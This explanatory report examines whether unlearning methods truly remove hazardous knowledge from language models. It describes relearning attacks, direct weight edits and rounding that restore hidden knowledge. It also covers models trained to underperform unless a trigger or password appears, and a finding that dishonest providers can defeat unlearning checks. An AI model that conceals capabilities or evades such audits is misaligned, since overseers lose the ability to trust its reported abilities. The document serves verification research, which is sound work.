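Kelley's first lesson for future inspectors is not to destroy evidence before someone has analysed it thoroughly. A single document can both explain how to build a weapon and prove how far a state had got. Shredding it early makes it harder to find out what else existed, but keeping it leaves one more copy that could leak.

Inspectors have also destroyed evidence they later needed. In Iraq, the nuclear team worried that it might have to leave at short notice, so it destroyed equipment and buildings quickly and didn't keep track of the remnants, which disappeared. When inspectors later asked about a building they had blown up, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had chosen to destroy it.

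One option is to give the dangerous material to someone who already has the knowledge. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it had a set of weapon drawings. The head of the IAEA at first wanted inspectors to destroy them on the spot, but then recognised their value as legal evidence and agreed to hand them to a state with nuclear weapons. That state could study the drawings properly and gained little it could misuse. The handover didn't settle whether Libya had kept copies, a question Kelley calls "impossible to answer".

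Another option is to remove the dangerous passages and keep the rest, as Switzerland eventually did, but then fewer people can check the conclusions. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, its published history of Iraq's weapons programmes, explains that UNMOVIC removed or generalised many technical details. Most of the documents behind it aren't public either, so readers have to trust UNMOVIC's account of them.

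The South African uranium accounts suggest that it is better, where possible, to keep records that show what happened but not how to do it. An electricity log helped establish how much uranium a plant could have enriched, but would have been little use to a bomb designer. A company that destroys a model could keep its access logs, backup inventories and a hash of the weights, so that an investigator could check for exact copies without having one. Someone has to decide to keep such records before the destruction starts, ideally years earlier, because records made during routine work are harder to fake than records made for an inspector.

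Inspection records have to be preserved. The IAEA kept the detailed files of its 1993 South African visits locked away in Vienna and didn't share them with member states, so no second set existed. By 2004 its staff could find almost none of the files. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them the next year.

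## Does unlearning remove knowledge from a model or hide it?

An unlearning method meant to remove knowledge from a model may only suppress it. The difference matters if someone steals the unlearned model, because a little more training may be enough to restore suppressed knowledge. The thief would get nothing dangerous if the knowledge were gone from the weights.

### Two ways to unlearn

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts each piece of text. A method called gradient difference reverses this for unwanted text. The developer collects a forget set, which holds material to remove, and a retain set, which holds material to keep. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss as

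$$L_{GD} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Because of the minus sign, training now makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The other term keeps it good at predicting the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets that term's weight.

The forget term in this formula has no lower bound, which is a weakness. If the model gives the right next word a probability $p$, its loss on that word is $-\ln p$, so every halving of $p$ lowers $L_{GD}$ by another 0.69, however small $p$ already is. Training can keep lowering $L_{GD}$ long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and this damages the model's other abilities.

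Representation misdirection works on the inside of the model. As a model processes text, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version, RMU, in 2024. They trained a few layers so that text on a dangerous subject produces a representation pushed towards a fixed random direction, while the representations of harmless text stay where they were. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the dangerous subject comes up. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, use a close relative of RMU with this loss:

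$$L = \alpha_f \left\| h(x_f) - \big(h_0(x_f) + c\,v\big) \right\|^2 + \alpha_r \left\| h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \right\|^2$$

Here $h_0$ is the representation in the original model and $h$ is the representation in the model under training. The forget text is $x_f$, the retain text is $x_r$, $v$ is the chosen direction, and $c$ sets how far to push. The coefficients $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ balance the two aims. The formula requires only that the representation of the forget text be pushed along $v$, not that the facts be removed from the model's weights.

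Developers can also filter the material out before training, or train a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, but both mean making a new model.

### A test with facts held back

Researchers can test an unlearned model by asking it about the facts it was meant to forget. The unlearning methods gradient difference and RMU both do well on this test, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that something is blocking it. Researchers can look for a block with a relearning attack, which means training the unlearned model further to bring the knowledge back. But if they train it on the facts it was meant to forget and it then answers correctly, they may have just taught it those facts again.

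Deeb and Roger, who did their work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found a way to separate the two explanations. They began with a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if

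$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In a second, hypothetical world, the organisation dates from 1949, and the same developer trains the same kind of model and applies unlearning to it. If the mutual information is zero, nobody could tell from the final weights which world produced them. Garg and colleagues' test for deleted data also uses two hypothetical histories and follows much the same reasoning.

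Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that don't help anyone work out one another. For example, learning when the World Health Organization began does not help a model work out when the Titanic sank. They make the model unlearn all of these facts and divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The attacker trains the model on $T$, and the tester then asks only about $V$. If the model answers correctly, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning, and training on $T$ must have undone whatever blocked them. This can happen because the unlearning treated both groups alike, so removing the block on one tends to remove it on the other.

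They used four datasets:

- events of the twentieth century and the years in which they happened
- MMLU, a broad general exam, sorted into subject categories with little overlap
- WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology and hacking, after dropping questions that shared information
- invented people with random years of birth

Each group had 157 questions. The attacker trained the model on four groups, or 628 questions, and the tester asked about a fifth group. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the testing, since a method that works only for one format hasn't removed the fact. Besides gradient difference and RMU, they tried training the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by no more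 than 5%.

They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same training}}$$

For knowledge from the model's original training, $R$ was at least 88% with every method. If the original model had answered 80% of the questions correctly, the attacked one would have answered at least 70% correctly. If the knowledge had been completely removed, the attacked model would have had to guess among four options, giving an accuracy of about 25% and an $R$ of about 31% in this example. The margin of error on each accuracy was at most about 5.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference.

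Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods would remove more if they didn't also have to preserve the rest of the model. They increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the material to keep had fallen to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the dates.

### Why invented facts make unlearning look better

The results were different for the birthdays, which belonged to invented people. No model could already have known them, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then tried to unlearn them. Recovery was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. As a control, they ran the attacker's training on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%. Since the attacker did little better against those two methods than on the control, they may have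 removed most of the knowledge in this dataset rather than hidden it.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, so the explanation is tentative, but a later result is consistent with it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. On TOFU, a popular benchmark of invented author biographies that researchers add by fine-tuning, most unlearning runs barely changed that sensitivity.

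Invented facts are convenient for researchers, who know exactly what they taught the model and can compare it with one that never saw the material. But a developer worried about weapons knowledge usually has to deal with what the model learned in its original training, so success on invented biographies is probably too optimistic a guide to how well unlearning would work on that knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to test their attack on a model that was certain to still contain the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze that half and ran the unlearning on the second half alone, so the unlearning could not change the layers that had learned the birthdays. Accuracy on the birthdays the model was meant to forget fell to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

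The attack could still miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because unblocking some facts might not unblock the rest. The test also needs unrelated facts, which rules out skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. This means it can't be used to check whether a model can still write malicious software.

### Other ways back

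Changing how a question is asked can sometimes recover facts that a model has supposedly unlearned. Deeb and Roger cite work by Lynch and colleagues, who got facts about Harry Potter out of such a model, in one case just by changing the format of the questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to score unlearning more strictly. It puts each question in 15 other wordings, adds versions with harmless sample questions in front, and counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every time. Scoring this way raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43%.

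Models that handle pictures have the same weakness. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, applied 13 unlearning methods to a model that could recognise celebrities, trying to make it forget three of them. After unlearning with RAZOR, the model failed to name the person in 94% of pictures, but when asked whether a picture showed that person, it said yes 93% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own that the model still recognised the person, because a model that said yes to everything would have scored higher. Stronger evidence comes from giving the model hints about the person's background, which cut the failure rate by 33 percentage points after unlearning with another method, RMU, compared with 12 points for the original model.

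Rounding a model's weights to make it smaller can also restore unlearned knowledge. Zhang and colleagues, whom Singh and colleagues cite, found this with several unlearning methods. A likely reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly, so rounding can give them the same values as rounding the original weights would. Someone could undo the unlearning by accident while trying to fit the model onto a laptop.

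Very little further training may be needed to bring the knowledge back. Ataee and Triantafillou list earlier studies in which it returned after training on harmless data and, in one case, after a single step of fine-tuning. Training on completely unrelated material has had mixed results. Singh and colleagues trained a model that had unlearned 100 historical facts on general-knowledge questions about other things. When the unlearning method was gradient difference, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2% to 51%, compared with 76% for the original model. When it was RMU, accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%. Dang and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia text didn't restore knowledge in their RMU-like models, and Lin and colleagues found the same with unrelated pictures.

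How each method blocks knowledge may explain part of the difference. Gradient difference trains a model to answer certain questions badly, which general practice at answering questions could undo. RMU redirects the model's internal activations only on particular subjects, so training on other subjects may not undo it.

### Misdirection with a chosen direction

RMU uses a random direction, and the choice of direction seemed to matter little for forgetting. Dang and colleagues therefore tried directions associated with a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. Scores on hazardous questions still fell, and the model's other behaviour changed depending on the concept. With the refusal direction, one model refused every harmless request in the test, up from about 4% before. A related procedure that removed the refusal direction cut the same model's refusals of harmful requests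 from 98% to 2%. A model's score on dangerous knowledge can therefore fall while the model becomes less safe in other ways.

Then they tried to restore the knowledge. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights on the biology questions in WMDP. The original model scored 63.9%, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Direction used for unlearning | Before the attack | After brief fine-tuning | After a direct edit to the weights |
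|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 29.1% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 44.8% | 62.5% |

A tester who had tried only the brief fine-tuning would have concluded that the truthfulness version was secure. The direct edit brought back nearly all the knowledge in all four versions. It requires the original model for comparison, and a thief who had the original would have no reason to attack the unlearned one. But it is still a good test for hidden knowledge, because it only cancels a single direction inside the model. One direction can't carry the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so the answers must have been in the unlearned weights.

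Attacks that used only text about hacking also restored the model's knowledge of biology. The direct edit again returned all four versions to between 62% and 64%, and fine-tuning returned the random version to 58%. As with Deeb and Roger's held-back facts, it is hard to see how text about hacking could have taught the model biology. Dang and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything, and acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge.

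Attackers who could only change the prompt did much worse, and their best result on these four versions was 41%. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach. That could be enough for a developer who keeps the weights private and only lets outsiders send questions. But it doesn't justify telling a regulator that the knowledge is gone, because the developer or anyone who steals the model can retrain it at any time.

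### Models that resist because they are broken

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using WMDP's hazardous material, and ran the same relearning attack on 11 of the resulting models. The attack raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for the model treated with RMU and by 30 for the one treated with a variant called Adaptive-RMU. Their other figures suggest that the original model scored about 56%, which would mean that the attack recovered roughly all the accuracy these two methods had taken away.

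Six of the models gained almost nothing. Unlearning had barely changed three of them, so they had nothing to recover. The other three had collapsed. Their perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, was about a hundred times higher than before in one model, which had undergone gradient difference, and about a thousand times higher in the other two. A verifier who looked only at low scores and low recovery would have picked these three broken models as the best.

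Collapse results partly from the missing floor in the forget term. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) addresses this by training the model to be uncertain about each word of the forget set and stopping once it is uncertain enough. Between forgetting steps, BLADE repairs any damage to the material the model should keep. The method held up well against rephrased questions and adversarial prompts. In one test on TOFU's invented biographies, the model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.2%. Some answers are easy to guess, so a model never trained on those biographies gave them 16.6%. The ideal is to match that second model, so BLADE overshot, and an unusually low probability could itself reveal which subject someone had tried to remove.

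BLADE's results got worse when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained the model on the original forget data. Because this attack used the facts in question, it may have retaught them rather than recovered knowledge that was still there. BLADE's design is stronger evidence that the knowledge remains, because it leaves the original weights frozen and stores all its changes in a small add-on. Switching off the add-on restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present as an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to undo. But a company that released a model in this form would also release the knowledge.

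### A method that mostly held

The best evidence for removal comes from Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to go on answering other questions as the original model would. For both aims it measures the distance between two patterns of answers, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JSD(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

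Here $D$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The combined measure can never exceed about 0.69, so training can't keep lowering the loss by making the model worse. Singh and colleagues' formulas also imply that if the original model gives "No" a 0.1% probability as the first word of its answer, the initial pull towards "No" is almost 300 times weaker than with a more common loss. They argue that a strong early pull does lasting damage to the rest of the model.

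The test of JensUn used 100 questions about five niche historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. The model had learned these facts in its original training, so the test avoids the problem with invented facts. The model still worked well after unlearning. Its accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 59.6% to 57.7%, and an automated judge rated its replies about as highly as the original model's.

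Further training on unrelated questions brought back only 3% of the answers. Training on harmless questions from the retain set brought back 23%, about the same as for RMU. When Singh and colleagues ran the unlearning for twice as long, the 23% fell to 3%. Rounding the weights didn't recover the knowledge.

In their hardest test, they trained the unlearned model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. This is close to Deeb and Roger's design, because facts about one historical episode reveal little about another. Out of 60 held-back questions, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 relearning steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model would have answered about 45 correctly, judging by its overall score. In a separate test on Salem alone, training on half of the 20 questions recovered one of the other ten answers.

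Nine out of 60 is a low recovery rate, much lower than any Deeb and Roger found for knowledge from original training. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 26%. By Deeb and Roger's reasoning, any answer that comes back this way was hidden, not removed, so JensUn probably didn't remove everything. Some of the nine may be lucky guesses, since the scoring gives the model many attempts at each question. The other 51 facts may be gone, or JensUn may have blocked each one separately, a kind of hiding this test can miss.

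### What outside tests have found

JensUn's figures come from the team that designed it, and methods have tended to look weaker once other people tested them. In the clearest case, Deeb and Roger attacked a model that RMU's developers had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also attacked a model provided by the developers of RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wider search for training settings, they got results as good as they could get from the original model. Singh and colleagues tested NPO+SAM, another group's method for resisting relearning, and saw accuracy on the forgotten facts rise from 15% to 58%. That result is weaker evidence against the method, because they had been unable to make it work properly on their data.

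Mmunlearner held up fairly well when tested by a research group that hadn't developed it. Lin and colleagues retrained their picture models on images of the forgotten celebrities. For a method called SLUG, 1% of the images was enough to undo more than 80% of the forgetting, while Mmunlearner didn't weaken much until they used half of them. SLUG's failure is hard to interpret, because the retraining may have taught the model the celebrities' faces again. But the result counts in Mmunlearner's favour, because the attack still needed many images despite that advantage.

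Neither Lin and colleagues nor Ataee and Triantafillou included JensUn, Singh and colleagues' method, in their comparisons. Another team could test JensUn against the direct weight edits that reversed the unlearning in all four of Dang and colleagues' models. It could also run JensUn on a model with more than 8 billion weights, the largest size Singh and colleagues tried, and ask the model about hazardous biology instead of the Cod Wars.

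## Can examining a model show that knowledge or training data is gone?

When an attack fails to bring knowledge back, either the knowledge is gone or the attack was too weak. Verifiers would like a test that doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. The obvious candidate is to compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the unwanted material.

### Same answers, different weights

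Ren and colleagues define unlearning by how closely a model's answers match those of a model never trained on the material to be forgotten. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a model that met this standard almost perfectly.

They first trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. Their never-trained model had the same design but learned only from the English. They then trained the bilingual model further, on text in both languages, to copy the never-trained model's predictions. For the loss they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two patterns of predictions:

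$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability the never-trained model gives to a possible next word $i$, and $Q_i$ is the probability the copying model gives it. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and in the experiment it fell almost to zero. Anyone comparing the models' answers would have concluded that the bilingual model had lost its ability in Korean.

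Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The copying model learned Korean much faster than the never-trained model at every learning rate they tried. They got the same result with arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

They also took a model with random starting weights and trained it to copy the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the never-trained model. Both copying models gave nearly the same answers before the Korean lessons, so the difference must have come from the weights they started with. Something of the original model's Korean had survived in its weights without showing in its predictions. (Lee and colleagues base a removal method, UNDO, on this result.)

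Retraining a model on Korean teaches it Korean, which would spoil many relearning tests. In this test, every model got the same retraining, so the retraining can't explain why one of them learned faster. The models were tiny, and Korean made up half of their original training text, a far larger share than weapons knowledge would in a real model. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to larger models. But one clear case is enough to show that matching answers don't prove the knowledge was removed.

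A verifier will rarely have a comparison model that was never trained on the data in question. For a leading language model, making one would mean paying for a second full training run, and a developer who had done that could use the new model and delete the old one.

### Comparing representations

Two models can give identical answers while working differently inside. The last step of a typical image classifier multiplies the model's internal representation of a picture by a set of weights. If someone doubles every number in the representation and halves those weights, no answer changes. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove more generally that a model can match a retrained model's output on every example and still have a different pattern of representations.

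They then measured how different the representations are in practice. They took a classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories and used several unlearning methods to make it forget one of them. For comparison they retrained the classifier without that category ten times, because retraining involves chance and no two runs end with the same weights. Their measure of similarity is

$$CKA(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\|XX^\top\| \, \|YY^\top\|}$$

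$X$ and $Y$ hold two models' representations of the same pictures, with one picture per row. $XX^\top$ records how alike each pair of pictures is in the first model's representations, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is close to 1 if the same pairs are alike in both models' representations, and doubling every number in a representation doesn't change CKA. The table shows some of the results, with an eleventh retrained model as a check.

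| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten category | Accuracy on the other categories | Average similarity to the ten retrained models, on forgotten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Eleventh retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.63 |

All four unlearning methods did about as well as retraining on accuracy, but none produced representations close to those of the retrained models. An unlearned model may differ from a retrained one because it has kept some information or because the unlearning has scrambled it, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. SCRUB's model resembled the retrained models less than the original model did, though SCRUB almost certainly did not add knowledge of the category. Amnesiac's score of 0.09 also looks more like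 scrambling. However, Yong and colleagues report that the mismatch is associated with faster recovery of the forgotten category in relearning attacks, which suggests that at least some of the models had kept something useful.

Some methods also overshot on a common privacy test, which uses a model's answers to infer whether particular pictures were in its training data. The score was 26% for the eleventh retrained model, but only 4% for Amnesiac and 5% for SSD. As with BLADE's overshoot, a score that low is a sign that someone has altered the model.

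Yong and colleagues redraw their set of retrained models at random 10,000 times and calculate the normal range of variation each time. If an unlearned model falls outside the range in at least 95% of the draws, they count that as a mismatch. If it falls outside in at most 5%, they say only that they found no sign of a mismatch, and they don't treat this as certifying complete forgetting. The method needs a set of retrained models, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

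### A lie detector test

Some police examiners use the Concealed Information Test. They show a suspect several plausible details of a crime, only one of which is true, and look for a stronger bodily reaction to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the idea to multiple-choice questions and doesn't require, for comparison, a model that was never trained on the information.

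The tester starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the tester records the model's representation at the end of each answer option, then averages the difference between right and wrong options:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{q \in K} \left( x_{q,\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}} \right)$$

$K$ is the set of questions, $x_{q,\text{right}}$ is the representation of the correct option, and $\bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}$ is the average representation of the wrong options. The resulting $w$ is a direction inside the model that tends to separate correct options from incorrect ones. On a new question, the tester picks the option whose representation lies furthest along $w$, regardless of the model's own answer.

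The direction seems to influence the model's choice. When Dingeto added it to the representation of a wrong option, the model chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The next table shows how often the test found the right answer. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Treatment of the model | Questions whose answers it had known | Questions it had never been able to answer |
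|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer falsely (eight models) | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Training to do badly unless a trigger appears | 85% | 30% |
| A lock that opens with a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts harmful answers | 90% | about 30% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 39% | 35% |

This test can distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that has undergone unlearning, even when both give a wrong answer. This helps an auditor who suspects that a company has only trained its model to hide the answer.

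But the figure for RMU can't mean that the knowledge has left the weights, because Deeb and Roger, and later Dang and colleagues, recovered most of what RMU and closely related methods had supposedly removed. Dingeto distinguishes concealment from erasure only at inference time, when the model is running and nobody changes its weights. Knowledge counts as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it back, and as erased if none of them can, even though Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning may restore some of it.

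In Zephyr, an outside model with 7 billion weights, RMU cut the lie detector test's success rate on biology questions from 91% to 46%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a relearning experiment on the same kind of model, also treated with RMU, in which training on just five examples brought the model's biology score almost back to its original level. RMU probably lowers the test's success rate by scrambling the representations that the test reads, while the facts may still be in the weights.

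A high reading is therefore good evidence that a model still has the knowledge. A low reading is evidence that users can't easily get the knowledge by prompting. That may be enough for a developer who never releases the weights, but it is weak evidence of what someone who stole them could do.

The test needs a list of possible answers, so it doesn't cover open-ended reasoning, as Dingeto notes. It also examines only what is active while the model processes a particular question, so it could easily miss knowledge that the question doesn't activate. As with a nuclear declaration, a tester can confirm what is found but not that there is nothing else.

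All of this also assumes an honest provider. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a dishonest one can defeat existing checks for unlearning.

### When the test supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which a tester pushes a model hard enough to put knowledge into it and then concludes that the knowledge was there all along.

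The language model Phi-1.5 came out before the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, so it can't have been trained on it. When researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, its accuracy on questions about others rose markedly. The authors are unrelated, so the training shouldn't have helped, but the questions probably share patterns that make the right option easier to guess. An unlearned model that "recovers" on this benchmark after similar training may therefore only have become better at guessing.

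Their argument about prompts is partly arithmetic. In an earlier study, researchers had used a computer-generated prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to almost 55% on roughly 1,300 biology questions with four options each. The model's vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so Feng and colleagues compare the amount of information that such a prompt can carry with the amount in the correct answers:

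$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}, \qquad 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The prompt was long enough, in principle, to contain the answers it seemed to draw out. But the earlier team had used fewer than ten questions to generate it, so it is hard to see how the answers to the other 1,290 could have got into the prompt.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology test until it had more or less memorised the questions and answers, then used that copy to generate a prompt. Putting the prompt before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can carry knowledge into a model. The prompt may also have helped the model better use biology it had already learned, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

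Their evidence about question format is harder to dispute. With one attack prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when testers checked which letter, A to D, it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning attacks similarly restored accuracy on the letters but not on the full text of the answers, especially after an unlearning method called NPO. Another test measured how short a prompt could get the model to produce the right answer. In that test, NPO appeared to work when the answer was a letter, but when the answer was a full text, the model did better after NPO than before it.

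A single score is therefore weak evidence of whether knowledge is gone. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers put as little new information as possible into the model, state how much they allowed, and report results for every format in which people might use the model. They also suggest treating memorisation tests as one-sided. If a model can still reproduce a text that someone tried to remove, the unlearning has failed, but if it can't, the test doesn't show whether the unlearning succeeded.

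The objection applies mainly to tests without a control. Lee and colleagues ran the same Korean training on a model with no earlier training. Deeb and Roger ran their attack on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, and Dang and colleagues restored knowledge of biology with text about hacking. In each case, the attack itself is unlikely to have supplied the knowledge that came back. Feng and colleagues give good reason to doubt relearning results on TOFU, but not the results of these three studies.

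### The same weights from different data

A regulator enforcing a deletion order may want to know only whether a model was trained on particular records, such as one person's photographs. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this can't be determined from the weights, although it seems easier to check because a record either was in the training data or wasn't.

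They compare a model to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical blocks and the builder used only one. If the friend who lent that block wants it back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. Nobody could tell from the castle whose block was in it.

Something similar can happen in training because a model usually learns from a batch of examples at a time. It works out how each example would change the weights, then applies the average. Different batches can have almost the same average, just as different groups of people can have the same average height. Let $w_t$ be the weights before a step, $w_{t+1}$ the weights after it, and $g$ the rule for updating them. A batch $\tilde{x}_t$ from a different dataset can stand in for the real one if

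$$\left\| w_{t+1} - g(w_t, \tilde{x}_t) \right\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that a verifier would accept. If one dataset can stand in for another at every step of training, Thudi and colleagues say that it forges the other. They prove that, however small the accepted error is, almost any dataset belongs to some larger one that a completely separate dataset could forge. The proof assumes that the model's owner can choose the size of the batches and collect as much data as necessary.

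Their experiment used only a small network that reads handwritten digits, far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. They matched individual updates to within 0.0001, and at best to within about a millionth, but none exactly. Still, the principle doesn't depend on the size of the model. If training with the record and training without it could both have produced the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights which one happened.

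A training log alone can't prove that a model was trained without particular data. The log lists the batches and the intermediate weights, and a verifier can repeat some of the steps to see whether they give the stated results. But computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the verifier has to allow a small error, and within that margin the same sequence of weights may be consistent with training either with or without the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an audit of unlearning can only check whether the owner ran a particular procedure, and that outsiders must be able to make this check.

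Proof that a model was not trained on a particular document matters most for privacy and copyright, where using the document is itself the wrong. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous whichever documents it learned from. Even perfect proof that it was not trained on a particular document would not show that it lacks the knowledge, because other documents may contain the same facts.

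### Proving that a procedure ran

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol for proving the procedure instead of the result. It relies on short cryptographic proofs that a computer carried out a stated calculation correctly. The company that owns the model has to take part from the first day of training:

1. The company makes a commitment: it publishes hashes of the model, the training data and a list of deleted records. It can't later substitute different contents, because the hashes would no longer match.
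2. It proves that it produced the model by running the agreed training procedure on the committed data.
3. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the company runs an agreed unlearning procedure, publishes new hashes, and proves that this procedure turned the old model into the new one.
4. It adds the record to the list of deleted records and proves that nothing on the list is in the new training data. The person who made the request gets a proof that their record is on the list.

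If $D_i$ is the training data after update $i$ and $U_i$ is the list of deleted records, the proofs establish that

$$D_i \cap U_i = \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad U_{i-1} \subseteq U_i$$

The first condition means that no record is in both $D_i$ and $U_i$. The second means that records are never removed from the list $U_i$, so a deleted record can't return in a later update. Anyone whose record is in $U_i$ can therefore be sure that it isn't in $D_i$, without seeing the data or the model.

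The proofs take a very long time to produce for the size of the models. Eisenhofer and colleagues began with linear regression, which fits a simple weighted sum to the data, on 100 records of ten numbers each. The proof of training took four and a half minutes to produce and more than a minute and a half to check. Proving the deletion of ten records took almost five minutes if the company retrained without them, and 53 seconds if it used an approximate method that trains the model to do worse on those records. For a neural network with four hidden units, or about 50 weights, the proof of training took 24 minutes. At the same time per weight, the proof for a model with 7 billion weights would take more than 6,000 years, even with only 100 training records.

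The proof of absence also applies only to a specific record, so the same content may remain in another record. Each record has its own identifier, so if two people submit the same photograph and one asks for it to be deleted, the other copy stays. A company deleting dangerous material from a dataset gathered from the web would have to find every page that repeats it. If the company and its users agree on an approximate method, the proof shows only that the company ran that method, not how well it works.

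### Replaying the training run

Verifiers could also repeat the training instead of using cryptographic proofs. Abdullah X (2025) showed in *Unlearning at Scale* that a repeat can be exact to the last bit. The original run has to save checkpoints and record the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the weights changed. To delete some examples, the system goes back to a checkpoint from before any of them appeared and reruns the training from there, replacing the deleted examples with blanks that don't affect the weights.

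The largest test used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. Abdullah X trained it further, deleted a random 5% of the examples, and replayed the run from a data store that no longer contained them. The result matched a separate reference run in every weight and in the extra values that the training software keeps between steps.

The replay took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original run, so it saved almost nothing. If the deleted examples appear at $m$ random points in a run, the first of them usually comes early, and everything after it has to run again. On average, the share of the run to repeat is about

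$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

On average, deleting one example requires repeating half the training run, and deleting 20 requires repeating 95% of it. For a leading model, this would cost nearly as much as training a new one.

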